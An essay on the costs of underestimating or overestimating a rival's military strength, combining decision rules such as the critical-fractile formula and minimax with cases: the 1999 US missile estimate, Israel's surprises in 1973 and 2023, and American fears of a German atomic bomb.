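# Underestimating or Overestimating a Rival's Military Strength: What Each Error Costs

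## Two possible errors and the calculation that favours the high estimate

Governments estimate their rivals' military strength because they have to build their own forces in advance. A warship or a missile force takes years to design, pay for and deploy, and the rival usually hides what it has during that time. A government that underestimates its rival builds too little and may lose a war or have to give way in a crisis, while one that overestimates its rival builds more than it needed. Defence planners have often treated underestimation as much the worse error, so they tend to prepare for a rival stronger than the evidence suggests. Their reasoning can be written as a simple formula, which favours a high estimate, but only by a definite amount and only under certain conditions.

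### Strength, intention and timing

How strong a rival is, what it intends to do and when it will act are separate questions, and analysts can be right about one and wrong about another. Raymond Garthoff's *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*, a history of the CIA's work on the Soviet Union, to which he contributed in the late 1950s, treats them separately, and the American estimates of 1950 show why. In August 1950 a CIA memorandum estimated that the Soviet Union had 25 atomic bombs available for use against the United States. The Soviet Union had no stockpile of ready weapons, so the memorandum overestimated its strength.

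In 1950 the CIA became more pessimistic about Soviet intentions without changing its projection of Soviet bombs. In April it had projected 200 bombs by mid-1954 and judged that even 200 would not necessarily lead the Soviet leaders to attack. The military intelligence offices and the State Department's intelligence bureau dissented, and two months later the CIA gave way. Garthoff describes a series of worst-case estimates between 1946 and 1952 that usually placed the Soviet capacity to attack a year and a half to two years ahead, so the predicted date kept moving later.

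This discussion concerns estimates of a rival's strength, though judgements about intention and timing often influence them. The best estimate is the strength that the evidence makes most likely, with nothing added for safety. The planning estimate is the strength that a government chooses to prepare for, and the difference between the two is the safety margin. If the best estimate is 40 enemy divisions and the government prepares for 50, the margin is 10. The government then has a surplus of 5 if the rival turns out to have 45 divisions, or a shortfall of 10 if it has 60.

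In principle, different people should produce best estimates, which are beliefs, and planning estimates, which are decisions, but in practice the division was less clear. According to Garthoff, nobody in Washington ever directly asked whether policy should deal with the most likely Soviet threat or the most dangerous one. That question was for policymakers to settle, but intelligence officers sometimes settled it for them by shading their estimates towards the worst case they found plausible. This left readers unsure whether a figure already included a safety margin.

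### The insurance argument

Garthoff reports the officers' reason for this. Underestimating the most threatening case could end in defeat, while overestimating it "would (it was believed) only bring over insurance". A householder who buys fire insurance and never has a fire loses only the premiums, which is far less than the loss of an uninsured house.

As a State Department intelligence analyst, Greg Thielmann often dissented from estimates he thought too high. In *Assessing Threats* (2016), he still considered it justifiable for senior defence officials to lean towards the worst case, because underestimating an enemy can be disastrous if war comes. The shocks he listed were mostly failures to see something coming: Pearl Harbor in 1941, China's entry into the Korean War in 1950, the first Soviet satellite in 1957, the Tet Offensive in Vietnam in 1968 and the attacks of 11 September 2001.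 He could think of no comparable penalty for an overestimate before the invasion of Iraq in 2003, and a large threat also helps to protect budgets.

So a planner who treats the two errors as equal is making a mistake. But the officers who make the insurance argument don't say how large the margin should be. Householders do not insure a house for ten times its value. To decide how much cover to buy, a planner needs to know its price, the size of the possible loss and how likely that loss is.

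### How large the margin should be

Shopkeepers face the same problem when they order stock. In *The Newsvendor Problem*, Evan Porteus (2008) explains that it arises when someone must decide how much to have before knowing how much is needed, but knows the consequences of having too much or too little. The name comes from a newspaper seller who must buy the day's papers before knowing how many customers will turn up. For a defence planner, the unknown is the rival's true strength.

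Let *u* be the cost of each unit of shortfall and *o* the cost of each unit of surplus. Suppose the government has already prepared for some strength *x* and is thinking of preparing for one unit more. If the rival turns out stronger than *x*, the extra unit removes a unit of shortfall and saves *u*. If the rival is no stronger than *x*, the extra unit goes to waste and costs *o*. Write *F* for the probability that the rival's strength does not exceed *x*. On average the extra unit saves *u* × (1 − *F*) and wastes *o* × *F*. It is worth buying as long as the saving is larger, and the planner should stop where the two are equal:

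*u* × (1 − *F*) = *o* × *F*, which gives *F* = *u* / (*u* + *o*).

The planner should therefore choose the estimate that the rival's actual strength has probability *u*/(*u* + *o*) of not exceeding. If a shortfall is as bad as a surplus of the same size, that probability is one half, and the planner uses the median with no added margin. The worse a shortfall is compared with a surplus, the higher the estimate should be.

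A course note from MIT OpenCourseWare applies the rule to Christmas ornaments that cost a shop $55, sell for $80 and go for $40 after the holiday. Ordering one too few loses the shop $25 and ordering one too many loses it $15, so the shop should keep ordering until the chance of selling one more falls below 15/40, or 37.5 percent. *Quantile forecast discrimination ability and value* (2015) describes a version for weather forecasting, in which a user must choose a level of protection before the weather arrives. As in the shop, the cheapest level on average is a percentile of the forecast, and the ratio of the cost of protection to the loss without it determines which percentile.

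Suppose a rival has between 200 and 1,000 missiles, with every number in that range equally likely. No number is the most likely, so the midpoint, 600, serves as the best estimate. Suppose also that each missile of shortfall does nine units of harm and each missile of surplus does one. The rule gives 9/(9 + 1), or 90 percent, and nine-tenths of the way from 200 to 1,000 is 920.

| Planning estimate | Average shortfall (missiles) | Average surplus (missiles) | Expected loss (units) |
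|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 100 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 760 | 36 | 196 | 520 |
| 920 | 4 | 324 | 360 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 400 | 400 |

A government that plans for 600 missiles has an even chance of falling short, and when it does, the average gap is 200 missiles. Planning for 920 cuts the expected loss from 1,000 units to 360. The insurance argument is therefore strong, because the margin of 320 missiles, more than half the best estimate, adds 224 units to the expected loss from surplus but takes 864 units off the expected loss from shortfall.

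In this example, a government that follows the rule perfectly will find, nine times out of ten, that it prepared for a stronger rival than it had. A surplus in one case is therefore no evidence that the planning was bad. To judge the planners afterwards, historians would need to examine either a long run of cases or what the planners knew at the time.

The size of the margin depends on the cost ratio and the planner's uncertainty, both of which the planner can examine. In the example, the planning estimate falls to 800 if the ratio is three to one and rises to 992 if it is 99 to one. If better reconnaissance narrowed the range to between 500 and 700 missiles, the estimate at nine to one would be 680. The margin would shrink from 320 to 80 and the expected loss would drop to 90 units, so reconnaissance and extra missiles are to some degree substitutes.

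The formula treats each missing missile as equally harmful, which is rarely true in war. A shortfall of fifty missiles may make no difference, but one of a hundred may lose the war. Where the harm rises steeply with the shortfall, the margin should be larger than *u*/(*u* + *o*) suggests, but the planner would still find it in the same way, by weighting each outcome by its probability.

### Planning without probabilities

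Some planners prefer not to use probabilities because they think nobody can give honest ones for a secret weapons programme. Decision theory has two well-known rules for choosing without them.

Under minimax, the planner finds the worst possible result of each plan and chooses the plan whose worst result is least bad. In the missile example, the total loss is 1 unit for every missile the government prepares for, plus 10 units of damage for every enemy missile beyond that number. (The 9 units used earlier are the 10 units of damage minus the 1 unit saved by not preparing.) Every plan's worst case is a rival with 1,000 missiles. Against that rival, the total loss is 4,600 units with a plan for 600 missiles, 1,720 with a plan for 920 and 1,000 with a plan for 1,000, so the minimax planner prepares for 1,000.

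Minimax regret is less one-sided. Regret is the difference between what a plan cost and what the best plan would have cost with perfect knowledge of the rival, so it includes wasted money as well as damage. If the plan is for 920 missiles and the rival has 1,000, the regret is 80 × 9, or 720 units. If the rival has only 200, the plan covers 720 too many, and the regret is again 720 units. Planning for more missiles would increase the regret against the weaker rival, and planning for fewer would increase it against the stronger one. A planner who wants to minimise the largest possible regret therefore also chooses 920.

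The minimax-regret estimate of 920 matches the one from the probability rule only because every number of missiles was equally likely. Suppose new evidence gives a nine-in-ten chance that the rival has between 200 and 400 missiles, with the remaining tenth spread evenly from 400 to 1,000. A planner using *u*/(*u* + *o*) lowers the estimate to 400. The minimax planner stays at 1,000 and the minimax-regret planner at 920, because their rules don't use probabilities. Their expected losses are now 660 and about 585 units, compared with 360 for the planner who lowered the estimate.

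The problem gets worse when the rival's maximum strength is unknown. The original example set a ceiling of 1,000 missiles, but real rivals have no given ceiling. Suppose an analyst describes a hidden factory that could bring the total to 1,500, and everyone agrees there is a 1 percent chance that the total exceeds 1,000. The minimax planner must add 500 missiles and the minimax-regret planner 450, while the planner who uses probabilities adds about 7. If someone then describes a second factory, the minimax planner must add still more, however unlikely that factory is, so the budget is limited only by what people can imagine. Worst-case planning usually considers only "plausible" threats, but deciding which threats are plausible still requires a judgement about probability.

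Worst-case planning can still be sensible in some settings. In the table above, preparing for the full 1,000 missiles cost 400 units on average, only 40 more than the best possible plan. Where the upper limit is firm and a shortfall is very expensive, preparing for the maximum avoids an argument about percentages at little extra cost.

### Possibility and probability

Scholars of international relations have long disagreed over the same question. In *Dueling Realisms* (1997), Stephen Brooks divides realists, who hold that states must look after their own security in a world without a higher authority, into two camps. Neorealists such as Kenneth Waltz treat states as responding to the mere possibility of attack, while those Brooks calls "postclassical realists" think states respond to its probability. Brooks is writing about the danger of war in general, but a planner estimating a rival's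 missile count faces the same choice.

As Brooks sets it out, the neorealist case rests on three claims: war can destroy a state; no state can be certain of another's intentions, which may be benign today and hostile tomorrow; and a state's own defences are the only assurance it has. Brooks accepts that all of this may be true but denies that it compels states to plan for the worst case. Even if war is destructive enough to deserve great weight in planning, a 1 percent chance of it should still count for less than a 50 percent chance. He suggests that the neorealist state is in effect following minimax.

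He also considers a psychological explanation from prospect theory, which describes how people actually choose under risk. People will pay far more to cut the chance of a catastrophe from 10 percent to zero than from 20 percent to 10, although the reduction is the same. This may be why a plan meant to cover every case appeals so much more than one that covers nine in ten.

But money spent on readiness could otherwise go to the economy, which military strength depends on in the long run. A state that always puts readiness first therefore gives up some of its later security for security now. Brooks points to governments that accepted more military risk for the sake of the economy, among them Britain in the mid-1930s and the Soviet Union in the late 1980s. His examples show that states do make this trade, but they are weaker evidence that it is wise, given that Britain was at war with Germany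 a few years later.

### "Could" and "likely" in the missile estimate of 1999

In 1999 the American intelligence agencies partly shifted a public forecast from what was likely to happen to what could happen. The forecast was a National Intelligence Estimate (NIE), the agencies' joint written judgement, on intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), which have a range of more than 5,500 kilometres. In the previous estimate, in 1995, the agencies had judged that no country other than the declared nuclear powers would develop, within fifteen years, a missile able to threaten the 48 contiguous states.

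Two events in the summer of 1998 upset that judgement. A commission under Donald Rumsfeld concluded that a hostile state could field an ICBM with little or no warning. Then North Korea launched the Taepo Dong-1, a rocket with a third stage the agencies had not known about. In an address on that year's report (*Speech by Robert D. Walpole*), Robert Walpole, the intelligence officer responsible for the subject, pointed out that the commission had described possible scenarios without estimating their likelihood, which his own agencies had to do.

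The unclassified version of the new estimate, the National Intelligence Council's *Foreign Missile Developments and the Ballistic Missile Threat to the United States* (1999), contained both kinds of statement. According to it, Iraq "could" test an ICBM able to reach the United States by the second half of the next decade. Walpole's *Statement for the Record to the Senate Subcommittee on International Security* (2000) gives the likelihood: most of the agencies' analysts thought an Iraqi test unlikely before 2015. Both statements can be true, but a reader who remembers only the "could" will expect a missile that most of the analysts did not. The published estimate includes the objection of some analysts that the prominence of "could" lent too much credence to developments that might prove implausible.

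Walpole's defence was that a thorough analysis needed to judge both what was likely and what was possible, since earlier reports had dealt only with likely scenarios and the Rumsfeld commission only with possible ones. The agencies also began to date a threat from a missile's first successful flight test instead of its deployment, because a government might threaten others with one missile after one test. This was not unreasonable given the surprise of the third stage.

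Joseph Cirincione (2000), in *Assessing the Assessment*, replied that the estimates had changed mainly because the agencies had changed their standards, since the foreign missiles were much the same. The agencies now asked what a country could do rather than what it was likely to do, dated a threat from a missile's first test rather than its deployment, and counted missiles able to reach any part of the fifty states rather than the 48 contiguous ones. The second change brought each threat about five years closer, and the third shortened the necessary range by some 5,000 kilometres because it included the western tip of the Aleutian Islands. Together, he argued, the three changes explained almost all of the difference from the earlier estimates. He also noted that the agencies had not judged every country by what it could do. In 1995 they had written that India, Israel and Japan could each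 build an ICBM within as few as five years, but had set the possibility aside because those countries were unlikely to try.

The record since then is mixed, and worse for the "could" statements than for the rest. By 2016, as Thielmann noted, none of the three countries had fielded an ICBM. Iraq had been working on a missile with a range of 200 kilometres when the United States invaded in 2003, and Iran had never tested a missile beyond 2,000 kilometres. North Korea, which the agencies had ranked as the most likely of the three, flew an ICBM in 2017, two years after the forecast period ended. Iran still had none in 2025. The Defense Intelligence Agency's *Golden Dome for America* (2025) said Iran could develop a militarily viable ICBM by 2035, "should Tehran decide to pursue the capability". The accompanying chart turns this possibility into a projection of 60 Iranian ICBMs in 2035, in the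 same row as the projected forces of China, Russia and North Korea, which already have such missiles. In February 2026 President Trump went further, telling Congress that Iran was working on missiles that would "soon" reach the United States. Landay, Pamuk and Slattery (2026) reported that, according to people familiar with the intelligence, nothing in it supported his claim and the 2035 assessment had not changed.

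### Margins on top of margins

Cirincione's three changes all went in the same direction, and each looked modest on its own. Safety margins build up the same way, often without anyone deciding how large the total should be.

Suppose an analyst estimates a rival's stock of warheads by multiplying the number of factories, the missiles each factory makes and the warheads each missile carries. To be prudent, the analyst sets each factor at its 90th percentile, a value with only a 1-in-10 chance of being too low. If the factors are independent, the chance that all three are at least that high is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 in 1,000.

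The total could also exceed the analyst's figure if one factor were enormous and the others ordinary, so the chance of exceeding it is higher than 1 in 1,000. Suppose each factor's 90th percentile is 1.5 times its middle value, and the uncertainty follows a lognormal distribution (a bell curve on a scale of ratios). Multiplying the three 90th-percentile values gives about 3.4 times the middle figure for the total, but the total's true 90th percentile is only about twice the middle figure. The chance that the rival exceeds the analyst's figure is then roughly 1.3 percent. A government that prepares for that figure is acting as if a shortfall cost about 75 times as much as a surplus, though it may believe it is using a ratio of nine.

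This result depends heavily on the three factors being independent. If one decision by the rival's leaders, such as a crash programme, would push all three up together, the chance of all three being high may be close to 1 in 10, and the stacked figure is about right. An analyst has to ask whether the factors share a cause before deciding that somebody has been overcautious.

Safety margins accumulate as an estimate passes from one person to the next. An intelligence officer shades a figure upwards, in the way Garthoff describes, and passes it on as the best estimate. A military staff adds its own allowance, and a minister who does not want to be caught out adds a little more. Each may be applying the insurance argument sensibly to the figure they received. The remedy is to keep the best estimate free of any margin and add the margin once, at the end, where whoever pays for it can see it.

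### What the rule takes for granted

A planner who stacks no safety margins and uses *u*/(*u* + *o*) exactly as derived still relies on conditions that fit a shop better than a ministry of defence.

The formula treats the rival's strength as a fact that the planner may not know but cannot change, just as a shop's order does not change the number of customers. Garthoff found that American estimators almost never considered that Soviet forces might be partly a response to American ones.

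The formula also counts only the money spent on a surplus. In the missile example, *o* was the price of a missile that the government turned out not to need. It left out any war begun because of a high estimate, effort diverted from other dangers, and useful things left undone out of fear of an overrated rival. If including these harms raised *o* from 1 unit to 3, the planning estimate would fall from 920 missiles to 800. If it raised *o* to 9, the estimate would return to 600, with no margin.

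Finally, the calculation needs good probabilities. At a ratio of nine to one, the planner needs to know where the top tenth of the range begins, and that is the part with the least evidence. Intelligence agencies have seldom provided this information. Friedman and Zeckhauser (2012), *Assessing Uncertainty in Intelligence*, reviewed 379 declassified American National Intelligence Estimates written between 1964 and 1994. They report that 200 examined a single possibility without explaining any alternative, and that only 16 gave a numerical probability, even counting expressions as loose as "close to even". Only one, on the crisis in the Soviet Union in 1990, gave numerical probabilities for more than two outcomes, so a planner using any of the others would have had to guess the 90th percentile.

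## Israel in 1973 and 2023: a rival stronger than expected

Planners who favor high estimates of a rival's strength can cite Israel's experience. On 6 October 1973, Egypt and Syria attacked Israel on two fronts. On 7 October 2023, Hamas, the Palestinian Islamist group that governed Gaza, attacked Israeli towns and army bases along the Gaza border. Israeli intelligence expected neither attack. Both times it misjudged the rival's intentions and underestimated how well the rival could fight.

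### What Israel believed in 1973

Israel defeated Egypt, Syria and Jordan in six days in June 1967, taking the Sinai peninsula from Egypt and the Golan Heights from Syria. By 1973 its military intelligence branch held a theory known as "the conception". According to the Agranat Commission (1974), the state inquiry into the 1973 war, the theory was that Egypt would not go to war until it had enough air power to strike deep into Israel and paralyse its main airfields, and that Syria would launch an all-out attack only together with Egypt.

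The theory was about Egypt's intentions, but it rested on a largely correct estimate of Egyptian air strength. According to George Gawrych's *The 1973 Arab-Israeli War* (1996), a US Army study, Egyptian pilots flew about 70 hours a year and Israeli pilots about 200, and the Egyptians themselves saw their air force as their weak point. President Anwar Sadat decided not to wait for better aircraft and planned a limited war. His army would cross the Suez Canal, hold a strip of Sinai within range of its own anti-aircraft missiles and inflict enough casualties to break the diplomatic deadlock. Israeli analysts knew that Egypt could not win a war like that of 1967, and wrongly concluded that it would not start a more limited one.

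The head of military intelligence, Eliyahu Ze'ira, had also promised about 48 hours' warning of an attack, enough time to call up the reserves who made up most of the army. The Agranat Commission found no grounds for such a promise, yet Israel's defence plans depended on it. In early October analysts explained an unprecedented build-up of Egyptian troops along the canal as an exercise. On 5 October they still rated the probability of war as "low". At about 4.30 the next morning Ze'ira warned that the attack would come at 18.00, but the Egyptians and Syrians opened fire at about 14.00.

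### The canal, the tanks and the aircraft

Israel would have been in trouble even with two days' notice, because it had also misjudged what the Egyptian army could do. Israeli engineers had raised sand ramparts 20 to 25 metres high along the canal, and planners calculated that Egypt would need 24 to 48 hours to break through and establish a sizeable bridgehead. Egyptian engineers washed the sand away with high-pressure water pumps, in many places within two or three hours. They had trained with the pumps, but the Israelis apparently missed the significance. The bridges and ferries were ready within nine hours in the northern sector but took more than sixteen in the south, where clay resisted the water.

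Israeli doctrine relied on tanks attacking with little infantry or artillery support, as they had in 1967. By 1973, the Egyptian infantry carried large numbers of Soviet anti-tank missiles and rocket launchers. On 8 October, a battalion of about 25 Israeli tanks charged towards a bridge at Firdan and lost 18 within minutes to missiles, tanks and artillery. That afternoon, a second battalion charged towards the same bridge and also lost 18 of its 25 tanks.

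The Israeli air force had planned to spend its expected two days of warning destroying the enemy's anti-aircraft missiles. Instead, it had to support ground troops while those missiles were still working, and it lost thirty aircraft in the first 27 hours.

The imbalance of forces at the canal made this worse. Israel had 18,000 troops and 291 tanks in Sinai, and only 460 reservists in the forts on the waterline. Egypt attacked with more than 100,000 troops and 1,020 tanks. By the next morning the Israeli division had about 100 tanks left.

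Israel continued to underestimate its enemies after the surprise attack. On the evening of 7 October 1973, Israeli intelligence estimated that 400 Egyptian tanks had crossed the canal, when the number was closer to 800. Israel based the next day's attacks partly on that estimate. The Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *Was Groupthink Responsible for Israel's Surprise in the 1973 War*, which disputes the usual story of the conception, describes an equally confident plan that Prime Minister Golda Meir and the American secretary of state, Henry Kissinger, agreed on after the fighting began. They assumed that Israel would quickly block both invasions and then take new ground.

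Israel's overconfidence about its military strength also helped cause it to misjudge its enemies' intentions. Avi Shlaim (1976) noted in *Failures in National Intelligence Estimates* that Israelis thought their post-1967 borders so secure that any attack would fail, and expected this to deter their enemies. Avraham Adan, who commanded a reserve division, could not believe on the morning of the attack that Egypt and Syria would risk a painful defeat. Had Israeli analysts understood that Egypt could cross the canal in hours and then fight under missile cover, they would have had less reason to think it was waiting for bombers before attacking.

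The Agranat Commission held Ze'ira and his head of research mainly responsible for the failure to warn of the attack. It also found that the army had no detailed plan for its regular forces to hold both fronts alone after a surprise attack, and it recommended removing the chief of staff, David Elazar. It did not hold Meir or her defence minister, Moshe Dayan, directly responsible, which angered much of the public.

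### How much Israel recovered in 1973

Within three weeks the Israeli army had recovered from its opening defeats, driven the Syrians off the Golan and advanced to within forty kilometres of Damascus. In the south it had crossed the canal and surrounded 30,000 to 40,000 Egyptian soldiers. The war killed more than 2,800 Israelis and wounded at least 7,500, in a country of just over three million people. Gawrych calculates that a proportionate American loss in Vietnam would have been 200,000 dead, about four times the real number.

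The underestimate was extremely damaging, but it did not destroy the state. This was partly because Sinai put a wide desert between the Egyptian army and Israel's towns, and Sadat had never intended to cross it in one campaign. Israel had much less protection on the Golan. Syrian forces reduced one Israeli brigade from 90 tanks to 15, which opened the road to the escarpment above Israel, but their commanders then hesitated long enough for Israeli reserves to arrive. From 13 October the United States sent Israel large quantities of arms. A defender cannot count on an enemy's hesitation, so the damage from this underestimate could easily have been much greater.

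### What the correction cost

Israel then prepared for far stronger enemies. Before the war, its government had planned to reduce compulsory national service. Instead, it doubled the standing army by 1982 and bought more artillery, armoured infantry carriers and equipment to counter missile defences. These purchases addressed weaknesses the war had exposed, but the total cost was very large for a small economy.

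HistorySaid's *Israel Military Spending 1970s*, which reproduces World Bank figures, puts Israel's military spending at 20.4 percent of gross domestic product (GDP) in 1972, 27.9 percent in 1973 and 30.5 percent in 1975. By 1979, the year of the peace treaty with Egypt, it had fallen to 19.4 percent. The yearly excess over the 1972 share from 1973 to 1978 adds up to about 39 percent of one year's GDP. Some of that money paid for the war and replaced lost weapons, so not all of it counts as overcorrection.

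The economy did badly in the same years. The Taub Center, an Israeli research institute, found that total public spending, civilian as well as military, exceeded 70 percent of GDP in seven of the eleven years between the war and 1984, when inflation reached 445 percent. Higher oil prices were partly to blame, but Shmuel Even (2010), in *Israel's Defense Expenditure*, thought the defence budgets of the 1970s and 1980s had endangered economic stability. *The Nagel Commission Report* (Shelah, Klor and Fadlon, 2025) refers to a "lost decade" for the economy.

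The Israeli government appointed the Brodet Commission in November 2006 to examine how much defence the country could afford. A war in Lebanon had intensified a long dispute between the finance and defence ministries, and according to Even's *'IDF is Undergoing a Multidimensional Crisis'*, ministers lacked the professional tools to decide which ministry was right. More than thirty years after 1973, the government still had trouble judging what its safety margin was worth. The commission reported in May 2007 that the defence establishment was in a crisis of budgeting, management, organisation, culture and strategy.

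Spending too little on defence can also damage an economy. The Institute for National Security Studies in Tel Aviv (INSS 2022) estimated that Israel lost $12 billion in output during the four years of the Palestinian uprising that began in 2000, and argued that the loss would have been larger without the spending that stopped the suicide bombings. A fair estimate of what Israel overspent after 1973 would have to subtract the losses from attacks that the larger army deterred, which nobody can observe.

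A cheaper correction was to change how intelligence officers worked. The Agranat Commission had found that the General Staff's intelligence branch produced every assessment that reached the government. Israel built up research staffs outside the branch and set up a devil's advocate unit within it. *Lessons from Israel's Intelligence Reforms* (Kuperwasser, 2007), written by a former head of the branch's research, described this unit as a small office of experienced officers who wrote papers against the prevailing assessment and sent them directly to the head of intelligence and senior decision makers. Such an office can put the opposing case before leaders, who may still not believe it.

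### A captured plan that looked too ambitious

Hamas was far weaker than Egypt, and Israel had ranked it below Iran and the Lebanese group Hezbollah. The Israeli military had assumed that Hamas was "neither interested nor preparing for a large-scale war", according to its own summary, quoted by Michigan Public in *Israeli military cites 'fundamental misunderstanding' of Hamas ahead of Oct. 7 attack* (2025). After eleven days of fighting in May 2021, the army had publicly concluded that it had dealt Hamas a severe blow. But the result had encouraged Hamas, according to the findings reported by Tania Krämer in *IDF admits grave failures ahead of October 7 Hamas attacks* (2025).

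Israeli intelligence officers obtained an outline of Hamas's plan of attack in 2018 and a detailed version, which they named "Jericho Wall", in May 2022. Ynet's *'Jericho Wall': IDF dismissed repeated warnings* reports that most senior officers who discussed the plan took it as a guide to how Hamas wanted to build its forces, and that only two or three junior intelligence officers insisted that Hamas could carry it out. Herzi Halevi, chief of staff from January 2023, said nobody had told him about the plan until after the attack. The officers who dismissed it were judging Hamas's capability as well as its intentions. The military's February 2025 report, which the BBC summarised in *Israel's military failed to protect civilians*, found that analysts had considered the plan "unrealistic or unfeasible".

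The Israeli army's worst-case scenario for a ground attack from Gaza was 70 attackers crossing at four to eight places, according to Ynet's *What we've learned*. On 7 October 2023, about 5,500 attackers came in three waves and breached the border in 114 places, according to JNS's *IDF presents internal probes of Oct. 7 failures*. Israel had 767 soldiers on the border, and the division responsible for it remained overrun for nearly ten hours, as JTA reported in *The IDF just released its report on Oct. 7* (2025). The attackers killed about 1,200 people and took 251 hostages.

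Israeli forces lost little territory and regained it within days. But unlike the Sinai front in 1973, this border had no desert behind it. Towns began at the border, and most of the harm was done before reinforcements could arrive. The war that followed lasted until October 2025. By late February of that year, it had killed at least 48,365 people in Gaza, according to the Hamas-run health ministry.

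The military's investigators reported in February 2025 that nobody had discussed in depth the question "What if we are wrong?" In November a review of 25 of the military's inquiries, led by Sami Turgeman, a retired general, concluded that the intelligence Israel already had "could and should have led to an alert", as JNS quoted it in *Doctrine of deterrence enabled IDF blindness*. The new chief of staff, Eyal Zamir, dismissed several senior officers that month. In July 2026 another retired general, Roni Numa, was still investigating why the army had misunderstood the captured plan, Israel National News reported.

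### Would a higher estimate have prevented the surprise?

In 2023, Hamas opened the assault with 1,175 attackers, while the army's scenario had 70. An ordinary safety margin would not have been enough, since even ten times the scenario would have been only 700. The army needed a more accurate best estimate, which it could have drawn from the captured plan.

A higher planning estimate could have saved lives even if the attack had still come as a surprise. *IDF probe* (Elisha Ben Kimon, 2026) reported that troops at the Paga outpost, where 18 people died, had never drilled for a large assault and had no defences prepared for one. Drills would have required few extra resources, but to enlarge its garrisons the army would have had to take troops from other fronts or call up reserves. It had put most of its intelligence effort on Gaza into the threat it feared most, an arsenal of about 15,000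 rockets, while remaining complacent about an infantry attack.

To prevent surprise altogether, a country has to act on every serious alarm, and most will be false. In May 1973 the Israeli government was worried enough by Arab military activity to call up some reserves, at great expense, although intelligence officers thought war very unlikely. No war came. Gawrych thinks this is one reason senior commanders barely questioned the same assessment in October. The call-up that Meir approved on the morning of the attack covered 100,000 to 120,000 people, 3 to 4 percent of the population, and Israel could not keep so many away from work for long.

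The trade-off is the same as in the *u*/(*u* + *o*) rule. Let *m* be the cost of a call-up and *L* the loss from being caught without one. If calling up the reserves would avoid that loss, it is worth doing whenever the probability of attack exceeds *m*/*L*. If *L* is fifty times *m*, the threshold is 2 percent, and a government acting at that threshold would mobilise when no attack was coming 49 times out of 50. The May call-up may therefore have been a good decision. The phrase "low probability" was of little use to Elazar in October, since it could mean 1 percent or 10. But the calculation ignores how each false alarm affects the response to the next, and that the enemy can hold exercises every autumn until the defender stops reacting.

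Hamas benefited from a similar habit. In the two days before the attack, its members activated 45 Israeli SIM cards. Michigan Public (2025) reported that officers of the Shin Bet, Israel's domestic security service, discounted the signal because a similar number had been activated at the same time a year earlier and no attack had followed. But The Jerusalem Post lists October 2022 among three occasions on which Hamas had come close to invading, so the earlier activation may have preceded a planned attack that Hamas postponed.

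A government warned of an attack can make limited preparations and enlarge them later, instead of ignoring the warning or mobilising the whole army. Elazar did this in 1973, moving tanks to the Golan from 26 September while intelligence officers still called war unlikely. By noon on 6 October he had 177 there. Gawrych believes that these reinforcements saved the Golan from capture. The Agranat Commission thought Elazar should also have recommended a partial call-up at the start of that week. On the night before the 2023 attack, the Shin Bet sent a team south to meet a possible infiltration, but it was far too small because the officers who sent it still expected only a raid.

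## The German atomic bomb, 1939–1945: racing a programme that had been shelved

In the Second World War, the United States overestimated Germany's progress towards an atomic bomb. American scientists believed Germany was ahead of them, and their fear of losing the race helped persuade the government to build a bomb. Germany had decided in 1942 not to attempt a full bomb programme. The Americans tested their first bomb in July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered, and used the next two against Japan.

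### What the Americans believed in 1942

In December 1938, chemists in Berlin discovered that uranium atoms split when neutrons hit them. Each split releases energy and more neutrons, which can split further atoms in a chain reaction. A reactor keeps the reaction steady, while a bomb lets it accelerate into an explosion. A bomb needs either uranium-235, which makes up only 0.7 percent of natural uranium and is very hard to separate from the rest, or plutonium, which forms inside a reactor.

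In August 1939 the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard drafted a letter to President Roosevelt, which Albert Einstein signed, warning that German atomic research had begun. One piece of evidence was that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines it had seized. The American government responded slowly. By November 1941 the government had spent only about $300,000 on fission research, according to *The Principal Uncertainty* (Houghton, 2013), a history of American atomic intelligence.

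More worrying evidence arrived in the meantime. Peter Debye, who had directed Germany's leading physics institute, reached the United States in 1940. He said the authorities had forced him out and that nearly every German expert on atomic physics was now going in and out of the building. Germany had captured a large stock of uranium ore in Belgium. It had also captured a Norwegian plant, the only one in Europe that made heavy water, which helps a reactor run. Werner Heisenberg, perhaps the best theoretical physicist in the world, had turned down several American jobs in 1939 and gone home to Germany. In June 1942 Szilard passed on a false third-hand report that the Germans already had a chain reaction.

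This evidence showed that Germany had the means to attempt a bomb and some interest in one, but not how far it had got. The American scientists estimated German progress from their own timetable. The chemist Harold Urey thought it "unsafe to assume" that the Germans had worked less efficiently than the Americans. He assumed they had started a year earlier, estimated that an American plant for separating uranium would take two years to build, and concluded that a German one would be running by the summer of 1943. Arthur Compton, who led much of the American research, wrote that if the Germans knew what the Americans knew about plutonium, they "should be dropping fission bombs on us in 1943".

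Urey had built a safety margin into what looked like a best estimate, as Garthoff's intelligence officers did a few years later. His method also made Germany look more dangerous whenever the Americans made progress. In early 1942 the Americans learned that a bomb would need less uranium and explode with more force than they had thought. Their fear of Germany rose sharply, though they had little new information about German work. Some scientists in Chicago expected Hitler to drop radioactive material on the city at Christmas and sent their families to the country.

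Reassuring evidence made little difference to American estimates of German progress. Vannevar Bush, the head of American wartime research, looked for German power stations large enough to supply a bomb factory. He found none, but concluded that the factory could draw on the existing grid. When German journals published articles on subjects that American censors had forbidden, American scientists suspected a trick. Both explanations were possible, but anyone who reasoned this way could hardly ever lower their estimate. In December 1942 Bush told the government that "almost no real information" was available, and that Germany might be six months or a year ahead.

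### Why Germany did not build a bomb

By then Germany had shelved its bomb programme. In December 1941, with the invasion of the Soviet Union going badly, the German authorities ordered an end to research that would not produce results during the war. The army soon handed its uranium project to a civilian research council. In June 1942 Albert Speer, the armaments minister, discussed a bomb with the physicists, who expected it to take three or four years. Germany needed the labour and raw materials for other weapons, and Speer put large sums into the V-2 rocket instead. The physicists continued with small reactor experiments.

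Historians disagree about how seriously those physicists had tried. Mark Walker, the leading historian of the project, thinks they worked as hard as their resources allowed, though the state never made the industrial effort a bomb required. Popp, de Klerk and Reed (2026), in *How Realistic Was the Threat of “Hitler’s Atomic Bomb”?*, argue instead that nobody ever started a bomb programme that could have failed. In Britain in March 1940, the refugee physicists Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls had worked out in a few days how a bomb could explode. According to Popp and his co-authors, nobody in Germany produced a similar analysis, so officials had no basis for deciding to spend billions.

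They also compared what a German bomb would have required with what the Americans used. A uranium bomb was out of Germany's reach. A few plutonium bombs might have been ready in 1944 if Germany had begun an all-out effort by about mid-1940, though even then success was unlikely. The Americans were therefore right in 1940 to think a German bomb possible, but by 1942 the danger had largely passed.

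### What British intelligence inferred

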